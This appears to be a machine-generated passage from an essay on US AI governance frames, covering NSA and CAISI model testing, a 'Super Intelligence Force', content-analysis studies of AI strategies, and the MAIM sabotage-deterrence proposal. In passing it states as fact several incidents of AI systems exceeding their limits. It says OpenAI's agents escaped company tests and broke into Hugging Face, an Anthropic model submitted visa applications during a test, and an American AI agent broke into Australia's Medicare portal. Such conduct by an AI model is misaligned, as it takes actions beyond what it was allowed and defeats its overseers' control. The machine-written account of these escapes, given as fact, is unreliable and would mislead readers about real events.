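
Allison's theory fits the European case well. The European Commission mainly regulates a common market and has no army, and it treats AI much as it treats other products that might hurt people. France has an army and a leading AI company, Mistral, and in 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in resisting strict rules for general-purpose models.

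### CAISI or the NSA as tester

President Biden divided the testing of frontier models among several agencies in an October 2024 memorandum. The civilian institute that became CAISI would run voluntary, unclassified tests, the NSA would run classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the Energy Department would cover nuclear dangers. Trump's June 2026 order gave the NSA's director the final say on which models to review, but other agencies did much of the preparation. CISA and NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, had 30 days to develop a standard for that decision, according to NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access*. They also helped the Treasury, the NSA, the Pentagon and the president's science adviser write the framework for companies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains.

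In October the Commerce Department was managing the reviews and had already handled top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). The NSA had not taken over completely, but it is unclear how much it and CAISI each contributed.

The case for having the NSA test AI models rests mostly on its staff's skill. They know what a dangerous exploit looks like because they write exploits, and they can compare a model's work with secret tools that a civilian tester may never see. CAISI, with about $15 million a year, can't hire many people like that. But the NSA also gains from flaws that nobody else knows about, and it can tell the public very little. Hacking is also only one of the dangers, so a model that helps someone grow a pathogen could easily pass the NSA's test.

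Congress has faced a similar choice before. In 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA a large role in protecting civilian government computers. Many in Congress disliked the idea of a spy agency overseeing civilian data, and in 1987 Congress made the agency now called NIST responsible for security standards for unclassified federal systems, with the NSA as its adviser. But a civilian agency that relies on the NSA's experts can still end up with the NSA's priorities. NIST later approved a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted, then withdrew it after documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in it.

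### The unpublished rules and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 August 2026, White House officials showed AI companies the finished framework for early access and said they would not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of its terms, based on people familiar with it and other reports. The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define either term. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and officials from across the administration will review it.

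During the review, the model stays in a secure environment that logs every use, and the company may have to limit its own employees' access. These rules are probably meant to prevent theft, but limiting internal use would also make an unreleased model less likely to escape from the company's own tests, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. If the reports are right, this is one of the few federal measures against misuse that would also help with loss of control.

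The framework doesn't seem to cover open-weight models. Their makers therefore avoid a delay, though some fear that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed. The framework also leaves out the Chinese open models that worry US officials most, but their developers would be unlikely to submit them for review anyway.

Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation have criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually opposes regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller companies complain that a few large ones heard the terms first.

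Keeping the tests secret makes sense. If officials published them, a foreign spy agency would learn what Americans look for, and a developer could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid review. These reasons hardly apply to the definition of a covered model. The White House could publish the definition and keep the tests secret, just as American tax officials publish the tax rules but not the formula that selects returns for audit. There is even less reason to keep secret the list of "trusted partners" who get models early, since early access is a commercial advantage that the government helps to hand out.

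A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Lori Trahan, one of its House sponsors, has argued that this work belongs "in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reports. Members of Congress can question a civilian agency in open hearings, and a company can challenge its decisions in court without facing classified evidence.

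Opponents can answer that the most useful tests will stay classified whoever runs them, and that a new overseer would need years to recruit people the NSA already has. Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office and helps lead Trump's AI task force, objects to legislation more broadly. He told Curi that the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and write rules that then have unintended consequences. This is a good argument against putting today's test thresholds into a statute, but it isn't much of an argument against choosing an overseer by statute, because the overseer could update the thresholds. If the present Congress doesn't pass the bill before it ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

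### The Treasury and the talks with China

Under Biden, White House and State Department officials led the AI talks with China. Under Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took over. He was already negotiating over tariffs with Vice Premier He Lifeng, which gave the AI talks a working channel and a negotiator whom Trump trusted. Bessent also had his own reason to worry about AI: what Claude Mythos might do to banks, an issue over which he had called Wall Street's chief executives together in April.

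The arrangement has drawbacks. He Lifeng is responsible for China's economy, and officials who meet to trade concessions on tariffs will be tempted to trade concessions on AI too. The Treasury also has little experience of testing models, so if the two sides compare their testing methods, as Bessent expected, he will need staff from CAISI or the NSA, and those agencies will have views about how much to reveal. State Department diplomats know more about verification and crisis hotlines, but the talks they and White House experts attended in Geneva in 2024 produced only an exchange of positions.

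### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members are Kupor, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of the four is an AI researcher. Clayton and Ferguson are lawyers, Michael was an Uber executive, and Kupor came from a venture capital firm.

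Clayton described the purpose in the language of the asset frame, as making sure "that we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and put Americans' interests first (Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026)). The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027. Each leader took a share of the work, as Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) reports:

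- Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, which will design a way for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and other problems.
- Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure.
- Ferguson leads one on law enforcement and responsibility.
- Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, oversee the accord that AI companies signed in September.

The Force also asked the president's outside science advisers to study AI risk. David Sacks, who had persuaded Trump to drop the May order, will lead the study. It will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The last topic brings the hazard frame into the Force's work.

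The Force's first case, in which an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, was also about control. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's leaders warned companies not to report incidents late, correct them poorly or avoid responsibility for them, but discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. The FTC can sue a company that deceives its customers, so it could act against one that broke a public promise of safety controls, but that would not help with a company that promised little.

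In November the Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force. Bonk (2026) reports in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* that it aims to keep AI from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". This frames AI as a weapon, which suits prosecutors because they need someone to charge.

The Force's most concrete result so far came on 3 December, when it agreed on deadlines with the companies that had signed the accord (Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026)). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company is late, but the accord sets no penalty for lateness. The companies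 will also choose their auditors before they settle the standards. Auditors who depend on the companies they audit have been a problem in finance, where Congress created a board to inspect auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. There is no similar board for AI auditors.

### Does the agency explain the view?

Some officials fit Allison's theory well. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, for example, is responsible for winning wars and wants AI quickly. But some agencies changed their policies after a new president took office, even though their missions stayed the same. In 2022 BIS refused nearly all exports of advanced chips to China, saying this would protect the American lead. In 2026 it gave the same reason for approving many sales of better chips. The Pentagon urged other countries to take precautions with military AI in 2023, but in 2026 Hegseth put speed first.

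According to Curi, Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight of AI companies, while Sacks and Michael are wary of it. Bessent's caution is weak evidence for the theory, which could have explained the opposite position just as easily. The Treasury worries about bank failures, but a finance minister might also side with investors who want fast growth.

Clayton is approaching AI more like a financial regulator than an intelligence director, who might be expected to concentrate on foreign spies and secret tests. He led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before taking his current job (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*). He is enforcing audits and reports to company boards, and he may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). American stockbrokers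 have such a body, which can fine its members, but the SEC supervises it, and AI companies have no supervisor comparable to the SEC.

Michael's personal history may matter too. He spent early 2026 trying to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain, and he is now designing the system through which Anthropic will report its accidents. Anthropic might hesitate to be frank with him because he has called it potentially hostile.

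The timing of Trump's appointments bears on Krasner's objection, because in two cases he set the policy first and then chose people to suit it. In a January 2025 order, he called for American dominance in AI and assigned the action plan to three White House aides, including Sacks, who already shared that aim. The text reproduced by CustomsMobile shows that the order let the other two, his science adviser and his national security adviser, decide which agencies were relevant. In September 2026 he signed an accord based on company audits, and five days later he announced that a former securities regulator would oversee it.

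It is less clear whether Trump chose the NSA because he saw AI as a weapon. Biden, who talked about AI quite differently, had also asked the agency to test AI's hacking skill. The NSA had people who could judge an exploit, which both presidents needed.

Officials also influence the president's decisions instead of simply carrying out his view. In May, Trump dropped the order on frontier models after a call from Sacks, who ran no agency. He signed it in June after Bessent, Wiles and Cairncross persuaded him that 30 days of testing would not lose him the race with China. He wanted to win that race both times, and the three had not changed how he saw AI.

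## What content analyses of strategies and speeches have found

The speeches, orders and strategies discussed so far are examples, and someone with a different view of events could have picked others. Content analysis can reduce this problem because researchers choose texts by a stated rule, sort passages into categories and count them, so others can check the work. They usually find several views of AI in one government's documents. They disagree about whether countries divide into American, European and Chinese camps, and few use categories that separate AI as a weapon from AI as a hazard.

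### Texts, rules and coders

The texts chosen for a content analysis can determine what it finds. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) counts 95 national AI strategies published by the end of 2025, but no complete database covers the many other documents that set AI policy. In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, a study of such documents, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues included only texts that focused on AI, covered AI policy in general, stood on their own and dealt with governance at the national level or above. The requirement to cover AI policy in general excludes texts about a single sector, so it would rule out most defense plans.

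Researchers then write a codebook, which defines each category and explains what to do in doubtful cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which compares people and language models as coders, includes rules for spotting "climate security" in United Nations debates. A passage counts if it connects climate change with conflict, instability or the work of the Security Council. A warning that rising seas threaten a country's existence is a borderline case, because the speaker may not be treating the danger as a security matter.

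Ideally, two people code the same passages separately. Their raw rate of agreement is misleading, because they would sometimes agree by luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Nearly all AI strategies praise AI's economic value, so coders can agree about that without agreeing on anything difficult. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and zero meaning no better than chance. Suppose two coders agree on 82 of 100 passages. If each labels half the passages "asset", they would agree on about 50 by chance, and kappa is 0.64. If each labels 90 of the passages "asset", they would agree on about 82 by chance, and kappa is zero.

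### Coding a passage from Biden's order

Suppose a codebook has three rules. Coders mark "asset" if the text presents AI as a source of national strength or warns of falling behind, "weapon" if the danger depends on who holds AI or how they use it, and "hazard" if the danger would remain even if only one's own side had AI. A passage from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells quote in their study of American security language, shows how coders would apply these rules.

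| What the passage says | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI "must be safe and secure" | None | Officials who hold any of the frames could say this |
| There are pressing risks in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure | Weapon or hazard | The cause could be an attacker or an accident |
| There are other "national security dangers" | Unclear | It names what is in danger but not the source of the danger |
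| Officials must deal with AI's "opacity and complexity" | Hazard | Owners may not understand their own systems |

A coder will mark the second row as "weapon" if they think of bioterrorism, or as "hazard" if they think of a faulty program running a power grid. The order goes on to say that testing should ensure that AI systems work as intended, which fits the hazard frame, and resist misuse, which fits the weapon frame. Coders who judge whole paragraphs would therefore record both frames, while those who must choose one label per sentence might record neither reliably. Nothing in the passage fits the asset frame, but another part of the order says that promoting innovation will allow the United States to lead in AI.

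### Topic models and language models

A topic model is a program that finds, without a codebook, groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents. Topic models are better at finding subjects than frames. *Assessing the Applicability of Natural Language Processing to Traditional Social Science Methodology* (2025) applied one to American presidential directives on security, and one of the resulting groups includes "inspection", "team", "site" and "treaty". A reader can guess from these words that the subject is arms inspections, but not whether the president welcomed them or feared that inspectors would steal secrets.

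Language models can follow a codebook. *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) describes a procedure for classifying frames in parliamentary speeches on AI, starting from Entman's definition of a frame. The model picks out sentences that contain one, summarizes them and proposes categories. A researcher chooses the final categories, and the model then assigns one or two to each sentence.

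Computers also allow much larger studies. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) covers 1.5 million speeches in 33 parliaments, of which 19,411, or about 1.3 percent, concerned AI. It examines the 5,317 that dealt with AI and work, and records separately whether speakers saw a threat or an opportunity and what they wanted done about it. Studies of military AI would benefit from making the same distinction, because officials who agree on the danger often want different policies.

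*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) compares how GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and a specially calibrated model classified AI policies. The models differed mainly over whether a document was about "safety and security" or "national security", the same distinction that makes Biden's order hard to code. Documents on cybersecurity often scored high on both, especially if they named no state or military as the attacker.

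### News stories and early AI strategies

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters and two outlets on defense and foreign policy. It looked for descriptions of AI development as a race or contest. The number of articles with such descriptions grew, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015. Most of them used the idea of a race to explain events, while others used it to call for action or criticized it, so a count of "arms race" mentions will include some critics of the idea.

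The center's follow-up, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources. Of the 125,567 that mentioned AI, only 3,207 used at least one of four frames. "Competition" appeared 1,702 times, "World Without Work" 688 times, "Economic Gold Rush" 670 times and "Killer Robots" 480 times. In 2020, competition was about as common as the other three combined.

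These figures are weak evidence of how officials frame AI. The program searched for words such as "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI and counted contests between companies as well as countries. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, supplied 380 of the 1,702 uses of the competition frame. The search terms for "Killer Robots" included both "autonomous weapons" and "existential risk", so that category mixes the weapon and hazard frames.

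Ulnicane's group studied documents closer to policy, 49 American and European texts from 2016 to 2018. Their authors included governments, international organizations, think tanks and consultancies. Six people coded the texts and met regularly to compare results. They found that the documents recommended that the state both promote AI and protect the public from its risks. A related study, *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?* (Ulnicane, 2022), found that AI policy documents promised economic growth and solutions to social problems without discussing whether the two goals were compatible.

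*The state's role in governing artificial intelligence* (2023) uses hand coding and a topic model to analyze 31 national strategies. It groups thirteen functions of the state into three roles: development, control and promotion. Every strategy included all three, in different proportions. East Asian and post-Soviet countries emphasized state-led development, EU countries emphasized control, and the United States, Britain and Ireland emphasized promotion of private companies. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) also finds that European strategies differ from others, giving much more weight to social welfare. National security was only one of the thirteen functions in the 2023 study, which therefore offers little evidence of how defense officials see AI.

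### Security strategies and speeches

CNTR Monitor's *A Global Perspective on New Military Technologies in National Security Strategies* (2024) covers 19 national security strategies from 12 countries, including the United States, Russia, Japan and Pakistan. The researchers sorted the technologies they found into 18 categories and 159 subcategories. All 12 countries mentioned computing. AI made up about 18 percent of the entries in that category, compared with 21 percent for defensive cybersecurity and 16 percent for offensive cyber tools.

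The strategies often named AI but seldom explained what it was for. France gave it a comparatively minor role among its military goals, while Poland's strategy described AI and other new technologies as a source of both opportunities and unknown threats. American priorities resembled Russia's more than Germany's, which shows the limits of comparing such lists, since two governments can want the same technologies because they expect to fight each other. The study leaves out China because the researchers needed texts in a language they could code.

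Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells came closer to measuring frames by applying 30 codes to 25 American texts. "Regulation" made up 20.3 percent of the codings in Biden's executive order but only 3.3 percent in a report by the National Security Commission on AI. "Militarization" made up 1.6 percent in the order and 10.7 percent in the report, which mentioned China 696 times.

Across all 25 texts, the code "catastrophic" appeared with "control" 41 times and never with "militarization". This suggests that people who warned of catastrophe were mostly not talking about military AI, though "control" could refer to human control of AI or to government control of exports.

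Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an agency's mission helps explain its language, which would support Allison's theory that officials' views depend on their jobs. They also note that most of the threat-based texts date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but consider this evidence inconclusive. Twenty-five texts are too few to separate the effect of an agency's mission from that of the administration. A text's subject can also shape its language, whatever its authors think. "Militarization" made up 43.7 percent of the codings in the Congressional Research Service report *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, as one would expect given its topic.

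*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, and finds that senators and company witnesses shared a belief it calls "AI nationalism". Speakers presented China as a rival and as an example of how not to regulate. Christina Montgomery of IBM, for instance, asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI rather than of the technology itself. The asset frame was therefore prominent even in hearings about making AI safer.

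### Do the United States, Europe and China form separate camps?

Schmid, Pham and Ferl (2024), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, compared 11 Chinese, 11 American and nine European Union documents from 2015 to 2023 and found more similarity than difference. All three described AI as a tool for meeting people's needs, a source of manageable risks and a military capability. An American commission called AI "a competitive advantage in any field", a Chinese plan sought a "first-mover advantage", and the EU's defense agency wanted "strategic autonomy". These phrases all fit the strategic-asset frame. The EU was the most open about risks and put more emphasis on human oversight.

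Only six of the 31 documents dealt specifically with military AI. The two coders also divided the texts between them and discussed doubtful points afterward, so nobody can calculate how often they would have agreed.

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in their original languages. They extracted 430 quotations and judged how much the two countries agreed about each risk. Agreement was strong on reliability and on telling users how systems work, and at least moderate on every other major risk except privacy. They found some concern in the Chinese texts about AI systems that copy themselves or evade human control, but the American texts discussed this much more.

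A coder who recorded only topics would count the American and Chinese documents as agreeing on dangerous chemicals, even though they raised the subject for different reasons. American officials were worried about a new means of attack, and Biden's order addressed how much AI would add to an attacker's ability to make a weapon. A Chinese state-linked institute was checking for illegal content, and it tested models on the subject under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography.

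The team chose to rely on discussion and sample checks instead of calculating a formal measure of agreement between coders. Sixteen of the 44 documents came from companies. Many of the American quotations came from Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked five months before the study appeared in June 2025.

*How countries write their AI futures* (Antoine and Chalmers, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring did not rely on keywords, so strategies with different vocabulary could still score similarly. The researchers then clustered the countries into four groups. One included the United States, Britain, Brazil, Bangladesh and several EU members, such as Italy and Sweden. Another included France, Germany, Canada and Saudi Arabia,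 and a third included China, India, Japan and Estonia. The fourth contained five countries whose strategies had little content on any of the eight themes.

This seems to contradict the study of 31 strategies, which grouped EU countries together. Part of the difference may come from the dates, because many governments have rewritten their strategies since 2022. The studies also measured different things. EU countries can all write about regulation more than the United States does and still differ from one another on data or public services.

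The groups are open to misreading. The American group's label includes "Climate", although the American text in the study, Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, promised to reject "radical climate dogma". A score for how much a text discusses a theme may not show which side its writers take. Security was also not one of the eight themes, so the study can't show whether China and Japan, which share a group, see each other's AI as a threat.

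### How well the categories fit the three frames

| Texts | Closest to asset | Closest to weapon | Closest to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| US news, 2012–2020 | Competition, Economic Gold Rush | Part of Killer Robots | Part of Killer Robots |
| 31 national AI strategies | Development, promotion | National security, in part | Control, in part |
| 19 national security strategies | No match, since it counts technologies | No match | No match |
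| 25 American texts | Threat-based language, in part | Threat-based language, in part | Risk-based language, in part |
| 31 Chinese, EU and US documents | Useful tool, military capability | Military capability, in part | Manageable risk, in part |
| 44 Chinese and US documents | No match, since it covers risks and rules | Dangerous capabilities, in part | Reliability, evading human control |
| 56 national AI strategies | Growth, innovation | No match | Ethics and regulation, in part |

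The asset frame is the easiest to find, and it appears in every study that had a category for it. This is good evidence that the frame is widespread. But several studies had no good way to detect the weapon or hazard frames, so the results are poor evidence that the asset frame is more prominent than the other two.

The hazard frame is especially hard to identify from these results. A strategy that calls for control may be about privacy or unfair hiring, and "manageable risk" can serve to reassure readers. To measure the hazard frame, researchers should record whether a text describes a danger as serious and whether that danger depends on who holds AI.

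### What the texts and counts miss

Public documents leave out classified views, so they are likely to understate the weapon frame. An official who treats a model's hacking skill as a weapon has good reason to keep the assessment secret, while publishing helps one who wants investment in AI. The unpublished rules for testing frontier models, for instance, are more relevant to the weapon frame than most published AI strategies.

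One government's documents can also give different impressions of its position on AI. Antoine and Chalmers acknowledge that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the United States elsewhere on their map. Defense One's *Men lie, strategies lie—numbers don't* (2026) counts one mention of AI in the 2026 National Defense Strategy, down from four in 2022. That same year, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon, in a separate AI strategy, to become an "AI-first" force. Yet someone who read only the National Defense Strategy would conclude that the Pentagon was losing interest in AI.

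Raw counts also depend on a document's length. The 2026 defense strategy mentions allies 61 times, compared with 151 in its predecessor, but it is so much shorter that it mentions them more often per thousand words. Raw counts don't measure tone either. Defense One judged just over half of the 2026 mentions to be demanding or derogatory, but none of those in the earlier strategies.

The US government has since renamed AI "Super Intelligence", so a search for "AI" alone will miss many official texts. A search that treats "Super Intelligence" as a sign of concern about machines that surpass people will wrongly count documents about ordinary software.

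None of these studies tests whether a frame changes later decisions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that arms-race language makes regulation harder to defend, and gives plausible examples, but it does not compare many decisions made under different frames. Such a comparison would need texts written before each decision, since officials often choose their reasons afterward. It would also need to explain why the same frame can accompany opposite policies. American officials, for example, cited their country's lead first to justify denying China advanced chips and later to justify selling it some.

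## How officials hold several frames at once

In all eight cases, from the cyberspace policy of the 2010s to the US–China talks, officials used more than one frame. The table lists the frame that most influenced policy in each case and the frame that competed with it. Choosing the dominant frame takes judgment, especially for export controls, where officials used the weapon frame to justify rules that mainly protected a lead.

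| Case | Dominant frame | Policy chosen | Competing frame and what it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace, 2010s | Asset | A military command, secret stocks of software flaws | Hazard: a review board that prefers disclosure |
| Third Offset | Asset | Project Maven, spending on autonomy | Weapon and hazard: little beyond proposals for human control of nuclear weapons |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Weapon | Work on an instrument by 2028 | Asset: its legal status stayed open |
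| Chip export controls | Asset | Near-total refusal, then licensed sales to China | Weapon: checks on military use |
| Change of course in 2025 | Asset in the US, weapon in the UK | An end to US reporting duties, renamed institutes | Hazard: testing continued, and grew in Britain |
| Pentagon and Anthropic | Asset | A demand for "any lawful use", then removal of Claude | Hazard: a change of supplier, but not of terms |
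| US frontier models, 2026 | Weapon, in the language of the asset frame | Voluntary tests of hacking skill | Hazard: an accord on audits, without penalties |
| US–China talks | Hazard | A dialogue and an incident channel | Asset: no limit on what either side builds |

Where the asset frame dominated, the weapon and hazard frames usually led officials to add a step, such as a review, a test or a licence condition, but rarely to stop anyone from building AI. When diplomats started from the weapon or hazard frame, the results were non-binding because of the asset frame. The United States took part in all eight cases, so this pattern may be mainly American.

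### Five ways to combine frames

Some officials take the frames in sequence, planning to win first and make AI safe afterward. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of this argument when he said that being ahead allowed the United States to discuss AI with China. The plan requires the leader to stop racing at some point. Jake Sullivan's aim of "as large of a lead as possible" doesn't include a stopping point, though Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period would provide one.

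Officials can also treat their own country's AI as an asset and a rival's as a threat. The US testing center CAISI looked for backdoors in Chinese models while it opposed foreign regulation of American ones. This is consistent as long as the danger comes from whoever holds the technology, but it doesn't account for accidents such as the one in which an American AI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

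A government can leave each frame to a different agency. In 2026 the Treasury discussed shared dangers with China while the Commerce Department restricted chips and the Pentagon ordered drones. This arrangement means some office is watching for every danger, but it causes trouble when two agencies want to handle the same thing, such as a secret software flaw, in opposite ways. A review board settles disputes over software flaws, but American officials have announced no similar board for frontier models.

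Vague wording keeps a coalition together because each member can find its own frame in the text, as Washington and Beijing can in the phrase "human control". But the dispute returns as soon as somebody has to apply the wording. Outsiders can rarely prove that the vagueness is deliberate. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are an exception, because observers recorded the late-night changes of wording.

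Finally, officials who don't know which frame is right can prepare for several. China added AI safety to its emergency plans while promoting AI throughout its economy. Hedging this way makes sense when the measures don't undo one another. Secure laboratories and patched networks, for example, are useful under any frame. But hedging also costs money, and CAISI's budget in 2026 was tiny compared with the Pentagon's request for drones. Drones cost more than model tests, and other agencies also test models, but such uneven spending offers little protection if advanced AI turns out to be a catastrophic hazard.

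### The national security memorandum of October 2024

President Biden used all three frames in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which he signed on 24 October 2024. He warned that a government slow to adopt AI risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". To protect the US lead, he made bringing in skilled foreign AI workers a national security priority and told officials to speed up permits for data centers and power lines.

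Other instructions fit the weapon frame. Agencies had to protect model weights from foreign spies and test whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Biden also ordered the US AI Safety Institute to test for dangers that don't require a hostile user, such as models that could carry out malicious acts on their own or automate the development of other dangerous models. His definition of "AI safety" covered accidents and unintended behavior as well as misuse.

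Biden connected the frames partly by treating American leadership as a first step that would let like-minded countries work together to reduce the risks of misuse and accidents. But he wrote that success would also depend on building effective global norms, not only on having the best technology. He ordered a list of prohibited government uses of AI and minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses, with a process for waivers.

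The memorandum left open what should happen if a test found a serious danger in a model that would extend the American lead. The institute would report its findings to the developer and recommend precautions. Because the testing was voluntary, the company would decide what to do, and competition would give it a reason to release the model.

Readers could emphasize whichever of the memorandum's frames suited their purpose. In *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, Castro (2024) presented the memorandum mainly as evidence that the administration took the threat of losing the AI race seriously. Three months later, the Commerce Department quoted the memorandum's warning about unintended harm to help justify controls on model weights.

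On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and the guidance based on it in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House said the old memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". Trump's stated aim was a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", and he included nothing like Biden's section on international norms.

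Trump kept part of the hazard frame. He required national security agencies to ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and to prioritize research on those properties. He defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, which would help with a malfunctioning system no matter who owned it. But control also partly meant control of suppliers. Three months after the break with Anthropic, he ordered agencies to ensure that no company could disable or alter a system the agencies depend on without the government's approval.

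Readers have also interpreted this text in opposite ways. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first, while Klare counts the memorandum as a sign of greater caution. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that Trump gives "lip service" to constitutional rights without telling agencies how to protect them. The disagreement shows that the wording is ambiguous, but not that the ambiguity is deliberate.

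### Superintelligence Strategy and its critics

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes pursuing three policies together. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt had chaired the congressional AI commission, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts.

Their competitiveness policy is that states should make AI chips and drones at home and bring AI into their armed forces, which fits the asset frame. Their non-proliferation policy fits the weapon frame, since it would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and giving risky capabilities only to customers whose identity a company has checked.

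Deterrence combines the hazard frame with fear of a rival. A state that rushes to build superintelligence could dominate the others if it keeps control of it, and would endanger everyone if it loses control. Other states therefore have reason to sabotage the project either way, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers.

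The sabotage could escalate. A state might begin by spying on a laboratory, then secretly degrade a training run, then openly attack a data center's computers or power supply. As a last resort, it might bomb the building. To prevent a wider war, the three propose that states build large data centers far from cities, make clear what would provoke an attack, and accept inspections. To protect a facility's secrets, AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether the facility was following the rules.

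They reject three other strategies. Leaving companies alone would let terrorists obtain dangerous models. A voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and nobody could verify compliance. An American crash program to win a monopoly would be visible from space, and China would probably try to stop it.

The policies partly conflict. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want model weights secured against terrorists but not against the best foreign spy agencies. They argue that security against those agencies would force American laboratories to dismiss many Chinese researchers, slow the laboratories' work and make escalation more likely. An official who mainly wants to protect a lead in AI would find this hard to accept. Both Biden and Trump ordered agencies to help protect American AI from foreign theft.

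Critics have concentrated on deterrence. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, among others, have questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. Under mutual assured destruction, states threaten to retaliate after an obvious attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to attack before any harm has occurred, based on a guess about a rival's research. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that governments cannot observe each other's progress well enough to make that guess. A state that guesses wrong might attack a data center that was only running a chatbot, or do nothing while its rival pulls ahead.

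Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipate part of this objection. They argue that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, and that the standoff should be temporary. Their argument is plausible for huge data centers, which satellites can see, but less so for a breakthrough in software. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) warn that a rival may find it essentially impossible to see advances made inside a small data center.

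Pruet and colleagues also consider when a state that is behind would attack. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, that state does better to wait, because an attack would harm it more than falling slightly further behind. It has a much stronger reason to strike if a small lead could suddenly become decisive. The threat of sabotage is therefore most credible when each side is also most tempted to race and a mistake would do the most damage. Deterrence also depends on both sides knowing what would provoke an attack, but Washington and Beijing have announced no list of provocations.

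### What officials say when asked

Documents go through many hands, so they are poor evidence of what any one official thinks. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people directly for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of them, 87 percent were serving or had served in the US government. The survey had more than 70 questions, which asked for rankings, choices, probabilities or written comments.

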